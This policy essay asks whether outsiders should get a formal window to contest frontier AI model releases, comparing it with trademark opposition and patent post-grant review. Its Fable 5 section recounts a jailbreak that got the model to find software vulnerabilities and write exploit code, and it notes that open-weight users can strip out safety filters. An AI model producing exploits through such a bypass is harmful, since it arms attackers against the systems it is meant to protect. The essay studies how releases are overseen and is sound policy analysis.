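# Should Third Parties Get a Formal Window to Contest a Frontier Model Release?

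## What would it mean to contest a model release, and who decides on releases now?

Several branches of law let outsiders contest a government office's decision in favor of an applicant. A company can oppose a rival's trademark before registration, a competitor can ask the patent office to cancel a patent, neighbors can challenge a factory's permit, and outsiders can petition the drug regulator against an approval. These procedures differ a great deal, but in each the objector files under set rules and an official has to answer.

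On paper, a developer in the United States can release a new AI model without asking anyone, and a person who thinks the release is dangerous has no office to file an objection with and no right to an answer. One proposal is an objection window, a fixed period in which people other than the developer and the regulator could formally contest a release and would have to receive a decision.

The proposal concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models available at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, defines the term in nearly the same way and calls it a moving benchmark. A model can qualify at launch and no longer qualify a year later, even if it hasn't changed. Lawmakers need a test that developers can apply in advance, so they usually use the amount of computation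 used in training instead. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations under an earlier federal rule and is 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts such a threshold only as a first screen, because more efficient algorithms make it less reliable and additional training that uses little computation can change what a model does without putting it over the threshold.

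### Forms of release, and which ones a developer can take back

Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it. The narrowest form is a limited preview, in which the developer gives selected partners access. A broader form is public access, in which anyone can send the model requests through a website or programming interface, but the model itself stays on machines that the developer or its cloud provider runs. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can copy and run it.

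A developer can end a preview by closing a few accounts. Ending public access through servers is nearly as easy. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic cut off every user of a new model within about five hours of a government order. But ending access doesn't remove what people have already made with the model, including any attack code, and customers who built products on it have to find a replacement immediately.

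Nobody can recall open weights. The developer can delete its own download page, but it can't delete or repair the copies people already have. Anthropic blocks many dangerous requests with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check the traffic to and from the main model. It can retrain them on its own servers when someone finds a way around them, but a person running a downloaded model can leave such a filter out.

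The timing of an objection matters far more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. An objection that succeeds three months after launch can still get a hosted model taken off the market, but an objection to an open-weight model would help only if it were decided before the weights were published.

### The parts of an objection procedure

Any procedure for contesting a release has to settle nine matters. The examples on the right are illustrations, not the terms of an existing scheme.

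| Part | What it settles | Example for a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How outsiders learn that a release is coming | A public filing with the model's name, the planned date, the form of release and a summary of the safety tests |
| Window | How long outsiders have to file, and what follows if nobody does | Thirty days, then release |
| Standing | What connection to the matter an objector must show | A hospital whose systems the model could attack; perhaps a rival developer; perhaps anyone |
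| Grounds | The reasons for which a challenge may succeed | The safeguards fail a published test |
| Screening threshold | What an objection must show before it gets a full hearing | A demonstration that the authority's own testers can reproduce |
| Stay | Whether the release waits while the challenge is pending | An automatic pause for open weights, a pause by special order for hosted models |
| Decision-maker | Who rules on the objection | An agency, an expert panel or a court |
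| Remedy | What a successful objector obtains | A repair, a narrower release, a delay or a refusal |
| Appeal | Who reviews the ruling, and how fast | A court, within a fixed number of days |

De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, drew up a similar list for reviews that the government conducts. It includes published criteria, a maximum review period, and release by default when that period ends. Reviewers would have to choose one of five outcomes (proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal power) and give written reasons. The developer could then appeal to a different authority. De Mooy had developers, their customers and Congress in mind, but an outside objector would need most of the same things, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the standard behind it.

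A right to object is stronger than a right to comment because an objector gets a ruling on the points raised and, usually, a route to appeal. An agency may have to read comments, but it doesn't owe each commenter a ruling. A veto is stronger still, since the outsider's refusal stops the release whatever the authority thinks. An objection can act as a temporary veto if filing it automatically suspends the release (a stay). If the authority then takes four months to rule, any objector can block the release for four months, including one who eventually loses.

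All this assumes that some authority makes a decision. A trademark opponent, for example, contests a registration that an office is about to grant. For American AI models, it is much less clear what decision there would be to contest.

### Who decides in the United States

Formally, the developer decides whether to release a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept that arrangement and added a voluntary review. It gave a group of agencies sixty days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a framework for working with developers. The process would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework,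 developers could ask whether a model met the threshold, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

Under the order's text, the access period lasts up to 30 days and comes before release to the trusted partners. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, although press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

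Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the framework provision authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a third party has no license to oppose. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so neither a third party nor a developer can go to court to make the agencies follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

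The agencies finished the framework around August 1, but the White House has not published it. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 and had no plans to show it to anyone else. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition from left and right asked the President in September to publish it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview.

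Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government responded on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The records include the seven-page framework, dated July 31, and 28 messages to AI companies identifying the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government cites national security, confidential commercial information and the privacy of internal deliberation, among other grounds. It argues that the partner names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence.

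Some of those grounds may well be sound, since a list of benchmark tasks would help anyone trying to build a model that slips under the threshold. But De Mooy notes that export-control rules have for decades combined public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment. Nor is classifying the tests a reason to keep the time limits or the criteria for choosing partners secret. Would-be objectors therefore lack notice, the first part of any procedure, because they can't find out which models are under review or what standard those models have to meet.

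Even the framework's scope is uncertain. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's account of its suit, says the framework applies to certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If so, it leaves out open-weight releases, the only kind that nobody can reverse. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

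On September 29 the President added a second voluntary instrument, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the President's preferred term for AI in general. The signers describe the accord as "morally binding", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but noted that other questions remained open. The independent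 auditor is the only outsider in the four layers, and auditing a company is different from ruling on a third party's objection.

### The Fable 5 suspension

The President's administration forced a frontier model off the market ten days after he signed the order that disclaimed licensing. The episode began with a report from another company.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, but held it back from wide release. On June 9, it released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger ones, went to the public. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had tested the safeguards beforehand, for thousands of hours in total by Anthropic's count. *How Amazon and the White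 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed the model's safeguards. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe further.

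The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company privately that it needs an export license. The Cyber Security News article *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* says the order relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a section of the export regulations. The license requirement covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both versions down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

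Anthropic protested the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter contained no specifics, that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Freifeld reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

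Restoring access took two and a half weeks of private negotiation. On June 26, Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce dropped the license requirement for both versions on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

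The administration gives a different account. Commerce said it was concerned that the models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level had to go through the administration so that the government could harden its own systems first. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the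 risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review, because letters of this type don't require one.

Critics object more to the method than to the result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* grants that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this version arbitrary because it came after launch, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, and under a law written for another purpose. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI after a similar call about GPT-5.5. This suspicion of unequal treatment follows a dispute earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist.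 The Center for American Progress, though hostile to the administration throughout, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it.

Kessler's denial is hard to judge because the government has not published the evaluation he referred to. He told the committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit within Commerce, does the assessing. Anthropic says researchers there later examined both the original and the new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to believe that a careful assessment on June 12, finished in less than a day, pointed clearly toward suspension, though it doesn't prove that nobody made one.

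### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI, this time before launch, to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A source said the reasons were the model's "Mythos-like" capability and a wish to be sure of the safeguards. Officials also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

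OpenAI complied. On June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies, and it said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. The Center for American Progress doubts that the word means much two weeks after the Fable order, although OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before that order. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

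### An objection without a procedure

Amazon's call was, in substance, a third-party objection to a release. It included evidence and reached people with the power to act, and the model was unavailable about a day later. Outsiders can also complain to regulators or sue after a release, but those routes are rarely as fast. Even by Anthropic's account, the report had some value because it led to a fix.

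The episode lacked nearly everything in the table above. Amazon had no published standard for what a jailbreak had to show before it justified a suspension, and Anthropic had none for what it had to rebut. Anthropic conceded that developers across the industry share no scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments have no agreed point at which to act. It has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this could one day supply the grounds and the screening threshold for a formal objection.

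Who made the decision also depended on which officials the other company alerted. Sexton writes that those officials had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, so the people who shut down Fable 5 were apparently not working from the same evidence as the government staff who had spent weeks testing it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to answer a threat that nobody had described to it. The 80 security experts who disagreed with the order could write an open letter, but no official had to reply.

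Access to this informal channel is very unequal. Amazon is a leading cloud provider, and its spokesperson said it was "not uncommon" for governments to seek its advice on security risks. A university researcher with the same jailbreak would have had no obvious person to call. Axios did not name the other five companies that called, so outsiders can't tell whether they were worried customers or competitors protecting their own products.

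The administration could fairly reply that if Fable 5 really had made Mythos-level attack tools available to anyone who asked, a procedure with a filing period and a hearing would have been far too slow, and a private call followed by an emergency order would have been the right response. Any formal window would have to allow for emergency action. But the government could still have duties once the model is offline, such as giving written reasons and a prompt hearing to the developer and to those who dispute the threat. Anthropic asked for something close to this on the night of the order, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

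## How does trademark opposition work before a mark is registered?

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that buyers use to identify who makes a product. Registration gives the owner stronger rights against imitators. Before the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) registers a mark, it publishes the application and lets outsiders oppose it. This procedure closely resembles the proposed objection window because the USPTO hears outsiders' objections and rules on them before it registers the mark.

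### One application, from filing to the Supreme Court

In November 2017, United Trademark Holdings applied to register RAPUNZEL for dolls and toy figures. It was already selling dolls with long blonde hair under that name. A USPTO examiner approved the application, and the office published the mark in its Official Gazette on April 10, 2018.

Under the U.S. Code's *Opposition to registration* section, anyone who believes a registration would damage them has thirty days from the mark's publication to pay a fee and file an opposition that states their grounds. Rebecca Curtin, a law professor and doll collector, filed on the twenty-ninth day. She argued, among other things, that the mark was generic and descriptive, meaning it names or describes the product instead of identifying its maker.

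A potential opponent can ask to extend the initial 30-day window for opposing a trademark. The USPTO's *Extensions of Time to Oppose* (2025), a chapter of the office's procedural manual, allows the first 30 extra days without a reason, the next 60 for good cause, and the last 60 only with the applicant's consent or in extraordinary circumstances. A potential opponent can therefore delay registration for about four months after publication without meeting either of those last conditions, and for about six months at most, before filing any objection.

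Once someone files an opposition, the case goes to the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the USPTO, and proceeds much like a lawsuit. The applicant files an answer. In discovery, each side demands the other's documents and written answers and questions its witnesses under oath. The Board can punish a party that refuses to comply. In *Corcamore, LLC v. SFM, LLC*, Judge Reyna (2020) described a company that lost its registration by default after it threatened its challenger with "procedural maneuvers", filed motion after motion and failed to send its witness to a deposition.

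At trial, the parties submit written testimony and briefs, and the judges decide from that record, sometimes after a short oral argument. They can refuse the registration, narrow it or allow it. The loser can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

The Board split the Rapunzel trial in two and first considered whether Curtin had the right to oppose. In 2023 it decided that she didn't. The Federal Circuit agreed in May 2025, and on April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the law firm Harness IP reported. The second phase, on the objection itself, never took place, so after eight years Curtin still had no final ruling on whether the name was generic.

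### What the applicant loses by waiting

A pending opposition automatically prevents the USPTO from registering a mark. No judge has to decide first whether the objection is strong enough to justify the delay.

But the stay covers only the registration. In the United States, trademark rights come from using a mark in trade, and the Board cannot stop anyone from selling a product. The opposition did not prevent United Trademark Holdings from selling its Rapunzel dolls during those eight years. An opponent who wants to stop the sales has to win an infringement suit in court. If the applicant gets its registration, its nationwide priority dates back to the day it applied, so a competitor who adopts the name during the dispute gains little from the delay.

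Waiting still does the applicant some harm, because without the legal presumptions that come with registration it is harder to act against imitators. An applicant that hasn't launched yet is worse off, since it must either promote a name it may lose or hold back the product. Automatically pausing registration for every opposition, however weak, is still tolerable largely because most of the applicant's business can carry on.

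### Who may oppose

The statutory phrase "any person who believes that he would be damaged" seems to cover nearly everyone, and the Federal Circuit once read it broadly, letting a man oppose marks that he said disparaged his beliefs (*Ritchie v. Simpson*, 1999).

In *Corcamore*, Reyna applied a stricter-sounding test from a Supreme Court false-advertising case. The challenger needs an interest of the kind the statute protects (the "zone of interests") and a harm that follows closely enough from the registration ("proximate causation"). SFM, which uses the name SPROUTS for its grocery stores, wanted to cancel Corcamore's registration of SPROUT for vending machine services. It argued that shoppers would think the machines were SFM's, and it easily met both requirements. Reyna saw no meaningful difference between this test and the older one, which already excluded those an earlier court had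 called "self-appointed guardians of the purity of the Register".

*Corcamore* concerned an existing registration. Judge Hughes (2025), in *Curtin v. United Trademark Holdings, Inc.*, applied the same test to oppositions, and Curtin failed both parts. She had argued that the registration would leave doll buyers with less competition, higher prices and fewer versions of Rapunzel, and had submitted a petition with 432 signatures. The court held that the rules against generic and descriptive marks protect commercial interests, and that any harm to consumers was too remote because it would reach them only through harm to rival doll makers.

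Crouch (2025), a law professor, pointed out that consumer protection is a primary purpose of trademark law under all modern theories. Hughes answered that consumers can benefit from a law that only businesses may enforce. That is convincing as long as some business has a reason to act. Another doll maker could have made Curtin's argument and would have had a commercial motive to do so. But if competitors keep quiet or settle, there may be nobody left to defend the public's interest in the word. Congress partly filled this gap by letting the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, petition to cancel a registered mark on some grounds, including that it has become generic.

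The opinion is narrower than the clear rule Harness IP takes from it, that consumers can't challenge registrations. The USPTO had urged the court not to require a commercial interest in every case, and Hughes agreed that the test depends on the ground of the challenge. For instance, the statute also forbids registering a government's flag, and a person with no commercial interest might be able to oppose on that ground. The grounds lawmakers set for contesting a model release would therefore also affect who could object, even if the law said "any person".

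### Private and public grounds in Europe

Curtin would have had more options in Europe. Under the trademark regulation of the European Union (2025), the EU's trademark office checks applications for "absolute" grounds of refusal, which are defects that concern everyone, such as a purely descriptive name. It doesn't refuse a mark on its own initiative for resembling an earlier one. The owner of the earlier mark, or of certain other earlier rights, has to oppose the application within three months of publication.

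The office writes to owners of earlier marks when its search finds a similar new application. It sent about 304,000 of these letters in 2023, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk. If an owner opposes the application based on a mark that has been registered for at least five years, the applicant can demand proof of genuine use, and the opposition fails without it.

In a European trademark opposition, the two sides get a cooling-off period to negotiate before they argue their case. It lasts two months, and both sides can agree to extend it by another 22, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The opponent gets its fee back if they settle in that time and the applicant withdraws or narrows the application. Stoyanova (2022), in *Opposition Proceedings against EUTMs*, adds that the office will later suspend the case for up to two more years if both sides want to keep talking, so negotiation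 alone can take four years.

Anyone else, including a consumer or a trade association, may send the office written observations on absolute grounds. The office forwards them to the applicant for comment and can reopen its examination. The sender doesn't become a party and so has no right to a ruling or an appeal. After registration, the same person can apply as a full party to have the mark declared invalid on absolute grounds, without showing a commercial interest. The USPTO accepts similar submissions before registration, called letters of protest, but after *Curtin* a consumer who thinks a mark is generic can't follow up with a comparable challenge as a party.

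### How many oppositions there are, and how they end

Most American applicants never face an opposition. The *Annual USPTO Intelligence Report* from GleanMark, which sells trademark data, counts 8,065 oppositions and 620,217 applications in 2025, or about 1.3 oppositions per hundred applications. The share of published marks that people oppose is probably somewhat higher, because many applications fail before publication, but the USPTO's regular statistics don't include it. In the EU, Marks & Clerk reports 18,421 oppositions and 175,709 applications in 2023, or about ten per hundred.

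The difference probably comes partly from what the offices check themselves. American examiners refuse marks that are too close to earlier ones, while the European office alerts the owners of the earlier marks and leaves them to object. An AI regulator that tested models thoroughly before opening a window for objections might receive fewer of them than one that relied on outsiders to find problems.

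The USPTO's latest figures, in *Fiscal year (FY) 2026* (2026), show that the Board received 7,650 oppositions in the year to September 2025, up 15 percent, and another 6,327 in the following nine months. The oppositions and cancellations it decided after trial in those nine months had taken an average of 151 weeks, with a median of 138. For comparison, an application takes about ten months in total, according to the USPTO's *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (2026).

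Roughly nine-tenths of that time passes before a case is ready for decision, during pleadings, discovery, motions and any pauses for settlement talks. The judges then take about 15 weeks on average to rule. The Board has an accelerated procedure, but both sides have to agree to it, and only four cases ended that way in fiscal 2025. The wait for rulings on contested motions has grown from 9.5 weeks in fiscal 2025 to 15.5 weeks. *US TTAB is doing more with less, but faces increasing AI hallucinations* (Robertson, 2026) reported that the Board was handling record numbers of cases with slightly fewer staff, and that more filings cited cases invented by AI.

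Few disputes reach a trial decision. The Board issued 190 in fiscal 2025, when it received about 10,500 new oppositions and cancellations. Katzenberg (2026), in *Zara's Owner Wins on Summary Judgment as TTAB Contested Filings Rise 5.5%*, found that the applicant or owner never answered and lost by default in 50.6 percent of the 2,537 cases that ended between April and June 2026. British applicants also often give up, defending only about 32 percent of oppositions between January 2022 and June 2023, according to a government release, *Statistics on undefended oppositions, no decision and ending with a hearing* (2024).

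About 60 percent of EU oppositions that closed in 2023 ended without a decision. Marks & Clerk takes this as a sign that the parties often settle, but the figure also includes cases that one side abandoned. It is hard to tell from these numbers how many objections were sound, since an applicant may default because the opponent is right or because hiring a lawyer would cost more than changing the name.

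### What would carry over to a model release

Some features of trademark opposition would transfer easily to frontier model releases. A public gazette would give outsiders the notice they now lack when the US government reviews a frontier model. The applicant gets its registration if nobody objects in time, and extensions of that time are limited. The tribunal can also narrow a registration instead of refusing it. For a model, that could mean giving access only to selected partners.

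The automatic stay would cost a frontier developer far more than it costs a trademark applicant. United Trademark Holdings could sell dolls while it waited, but a developer can't sell public access to a model while its release is on hold. A dispute lasting 151 weeks would probably outlast the model's time at the frontier. The American rules on extensions alone, if copied unchanged, would let an outsider delay a release for four months without making an objection. The high default rate is a poor guide to how developers would respond, since they have much more at stake than a small business that can pick another name. But they would also be under more pressure to settle, because each week of delay would cost them more.

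Settlement usually works in trademark cases because opposition mostly protects identifiable private rights. The typical opponent owns an earlier mark, can prove ownership with a certificate, and would suffer the loss itself. If it agrees to let the newcomer use the name on different goods, the party with the most to lose has accepted the result. The people a dangerous model might harm are much harder to identify. A hospital can't show in advance that an attacker would choose it over another hospital, and most individuals at risk would never hear of the proceeding.

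If lawmakers limited objections to commercial interests like those in *Curtin*, a rival developer would easily qualify, but most of the people at risk would be excluded. The rival could also drop a well-founded objection in exchange for a license or a cloud contract, even though the danger remained. A regulator would at least need the power to pursue an objection after the objector withdraws it. The European office has a similar power, since it can reopen its examination of absolute grounds on its own initiative at any time before registration.

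The European treatment of public grounds looks like a better starting point, because anyone can submit written observations before registration and bring a full challenge afterward. That order suits trademarks because the office can declare a registration invalid and treat it as if it had never had legal effect. It could also work for a hosted model. But people who object to an open-weight release on public grounds would need a full hearing before the release, the stage at which European trademark law allows them only written observations.

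## How does patent law let outsiders challenge a grant after it is made?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally until 20 years after the application. Numbered statements called claims define what the patent covers. Challengers attack claims one by one, so a patent can lose some and keep the rest. In the United States, an examiner at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides whether to grant a patent. Outsiders can do little before that decision except send in documents, so their main chance to challenge a patent comes after it is granted.

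### A post-grant review from petition to ruling

Congress created post-grant review in the America Invents Act of 2011. The U.S. Code's *Post-grant review* section gives anyone except the patent's owner nine months after the grant to petition the USPTO to cancel claims. The petitioner doesn't have to be a competitor or show any harm, so a doll collector like Rebecca Curtin could file.

Outsiders can challenge a patent in post-grant review on nearly as wide a range of grounds as in court. *Post-Grant Review*, a guide by the law firm Marshall Gerstein, lists them: the invention was not new or was obvious, someone had already sold it or used it publicly, the patent doesn't explain it well enough, the claims are too vague, or the law doesn't allow patents on that kind of subject matter.

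A petitioner must present its case at the outset, including the evidence against each claim and any expert statements. It must also name every real party in interest, meaning the people or companies on whose behalf it brings the challenge. The USPTO publishes the petition, and the patent owner can argue in reply that no review should start.

The USPTO's Director then has three months to decide whether to start a review, a step called institution. The U.S. Code requires the petition either to show that at least one challenged claim is "more likely than not" invalid or to raise a new or unsettled legal question that matters to other patents.

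If the Director institutes the review, judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board hear it. The U.S. Code's *Conduct of post-grant review* section gives them one year to decide, plus up to six months for good cause. Each side can demand only evidence directly related to factual assertions made by either side. The owner can propose narrower claims but not broader ones. The loser can appeal to the Federal Circuit, but a challenger who appeals needs legal standing, which it didn't need at the USPTO.

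The owner normally has three months to reply to the petition, and a ruling comes about 18 months after filing. That is much faster than a trademark opposition, which has no statutory deadline. But someone who petitions on the last permitted day may not get a ruling until 27 months after the grant, or 33 if the deadline is extended, and the patent stays in force during that time.

A challenger that loses a final decision can't later raise, at the USPTO or in court, any ground it raised or reasonably could have raised. This rule, called estoppel, bars many arguments after post-grant review because the challenger could have raised almost any ground there. It also covers the real parties in interest. If they weren't named, a company could keep filing challenges through different proxies.

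The USPTO has lately been much stricter in enforcing the rule that petitioners must name the parties behind them (Deshpande, Ankenbrand and colleagues, *USPTO Hour*, 2026). In February 2026 the Director ended one case over an undisclosed party, even though the Board had already issued its final decision. In March the Director held that a foreign government can't be a petitioner or stand behind one.

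If the two sides settle, estoppel doesn't apply, but they must file a copy of their agreement. The Board may still decide the case even if no challenger remains.

### Why most challengers wait

Hardly anyone uses post-grant review. The USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025) counts 72 petitions in the year to September 2025. The office grants more than 300,000 patents a year, so that is about two petitions for every 10,000 grants.

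In the same year, challengers filed 1,361 petitions for inter partes review, which becomes available nine months after the grant or once any post-grant review has ended. The grounds are narrower than in post-grant review. According to PolicyRisk's *Inter Partes Review*, a summary of the statute, challengers can argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious, and can rely only on earlier patents and printed publications. They must show a "reasonable likelihood" of defeating at least one claim, a slightly easier threshold to meet than the one for post-grant review. A company that the patent owner has sued must file within a year, but otherwise there is no fixed deadline.

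More than 80 percent of these reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the petitioner is also attacking the patent, according to the USPTO's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025). That probably explains much of the delay. A company often learns that a patent matters to it only when the owner demands money, usually long after the nine months have ended. Challenging every doubtful patent early would be expensive, and a company that lost couldn't reuse arguments it might need later.

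Objectors to a model release would face a similar timing problem. Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak of Fable 5 two days after the public launch. A window that closed before launch would have helped them only if they'd had access to the model and its safeguards by then.

### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

The Director can refuse to review a patent even when a petition meets the threshold, and the USPTO began using this discretion far more in 2025. RPX, a company that helps businesses deal with patent claims, traces the change to February 2025 in *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026). That month, acting Director Coke Morgan Stewart withdrew guidance that had limited such refusals. In March, Stewart took over the discretionary decisions and added new factors, including "settled expectations", the idea that owners should be able to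 rely on a patent that has been in force for several years.

In October the new Director, John Squires, took over the decisions on the merits as well. The USPTO announced that he would consult at least three judges and normally issue only a summary notice. In March 2026 he also began considering whether the products in dispute were made in the United States and whether the petitioner was a small business that the patent owner had sued.

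The share of petitions that led to a review fell from 68 percent in fiscal 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, and to 38 percent in the nine months to June 2026, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). Nearly all of the fall came from discretionary refusals. In those nine months, the Director refused 407 of 681 petitions at the discretionary stage. Three-quarters of the petitions that passed that stage succeeded.

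Challengers responded by filing only 355 petitions for inter partes review in those nine months, about a third of the previous year's pace. Petitions for post-grant review fell slightly, to 40, perhaps because the USPTO now counts an early challenge in the petitioner's favor.

Some objections moved to another procedure. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026), from a company that challenges patents for its members, found that requests for ex parte reexamination had outnumbered Board petitions for two quarters in a row. In a reexamination, an outsider can submit earlier patents and publications, but after that only the examiner and the owner take part. Closing off Board petitions, which give outsiders a stronger right, didn't end the disputes, but it left many challengers without a hearing.

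In October 2025 the USPTO also proposed a rule to make some refusals of inter partes review automatic. A petitioner would have to give up arguing anywhere else that the invention was obvious or not new. The Board would refuse any petition against a claim that had already survived such a challenge in court or at the USPTO, even one brought by someone else. It would also refuse any petition if a parallel case was likely to be decided first. New evidence would not be enough for an exception.

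The USPTO's main argument is that repeated reviews can defeat a patent that most experts would uphold. In its example, a patent that 70 percent of experienced practitioners would uphold has a 70 percent chance of surviving one fresh review, a 49 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7) of surviving two, and a 34 percent chance of surviving three. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stronger patents, adds that a win protects the owner only against that challenger and its associates. Another challenger can start again, and a small company may run out of money. The USPTO also says that pausing a court case for a review delays the dispute by at least 18 months if the owner wins the review.

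If enough people can each demand a new ruling from a fallible tribunal, one of them will probably win eventually, even against a good patent. The multiplication overstates this danger because it treats the reviews as independent, when a second panel often sees much the same evidence as the first and knows how it ruled.

Opponents of the rule think one failed challenge is far too little reason to shield a patent from other challengers. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, and 22 law professors wrote in a letter that the rule would block people who could not have filed earlier and had found new evidence. They estimate that an inter partes review costs about a fifth as much as a trial, so an accused company that has to defend itself in court, as the USPTO says it still can, would pay much more. They also cite research that found the Board's work had a positive effect on innovation, although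 one of the two researchers signed the letter.

The professors' letter overstates the effect of settled expectations when it says they prevent any challenge to two-thirds of issued patents. The USPTO has made exceptions, for example where the owner had never sold, licensed or enforced the invention in the petitioner's field. The letter's complaint that Squires had denied all of the first 91 petitions was fair at the time, but the USPTO later granted reviews. The professors also concede some merit in refusing late petitions from companies that have just lost in court.

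A release authority could collect every objection filed by a fixed date and rule on them together. The developer would then face one decision rather than endless challenges, and an objector who was weak or friendly to the developer couldn't prevent others from being heard.

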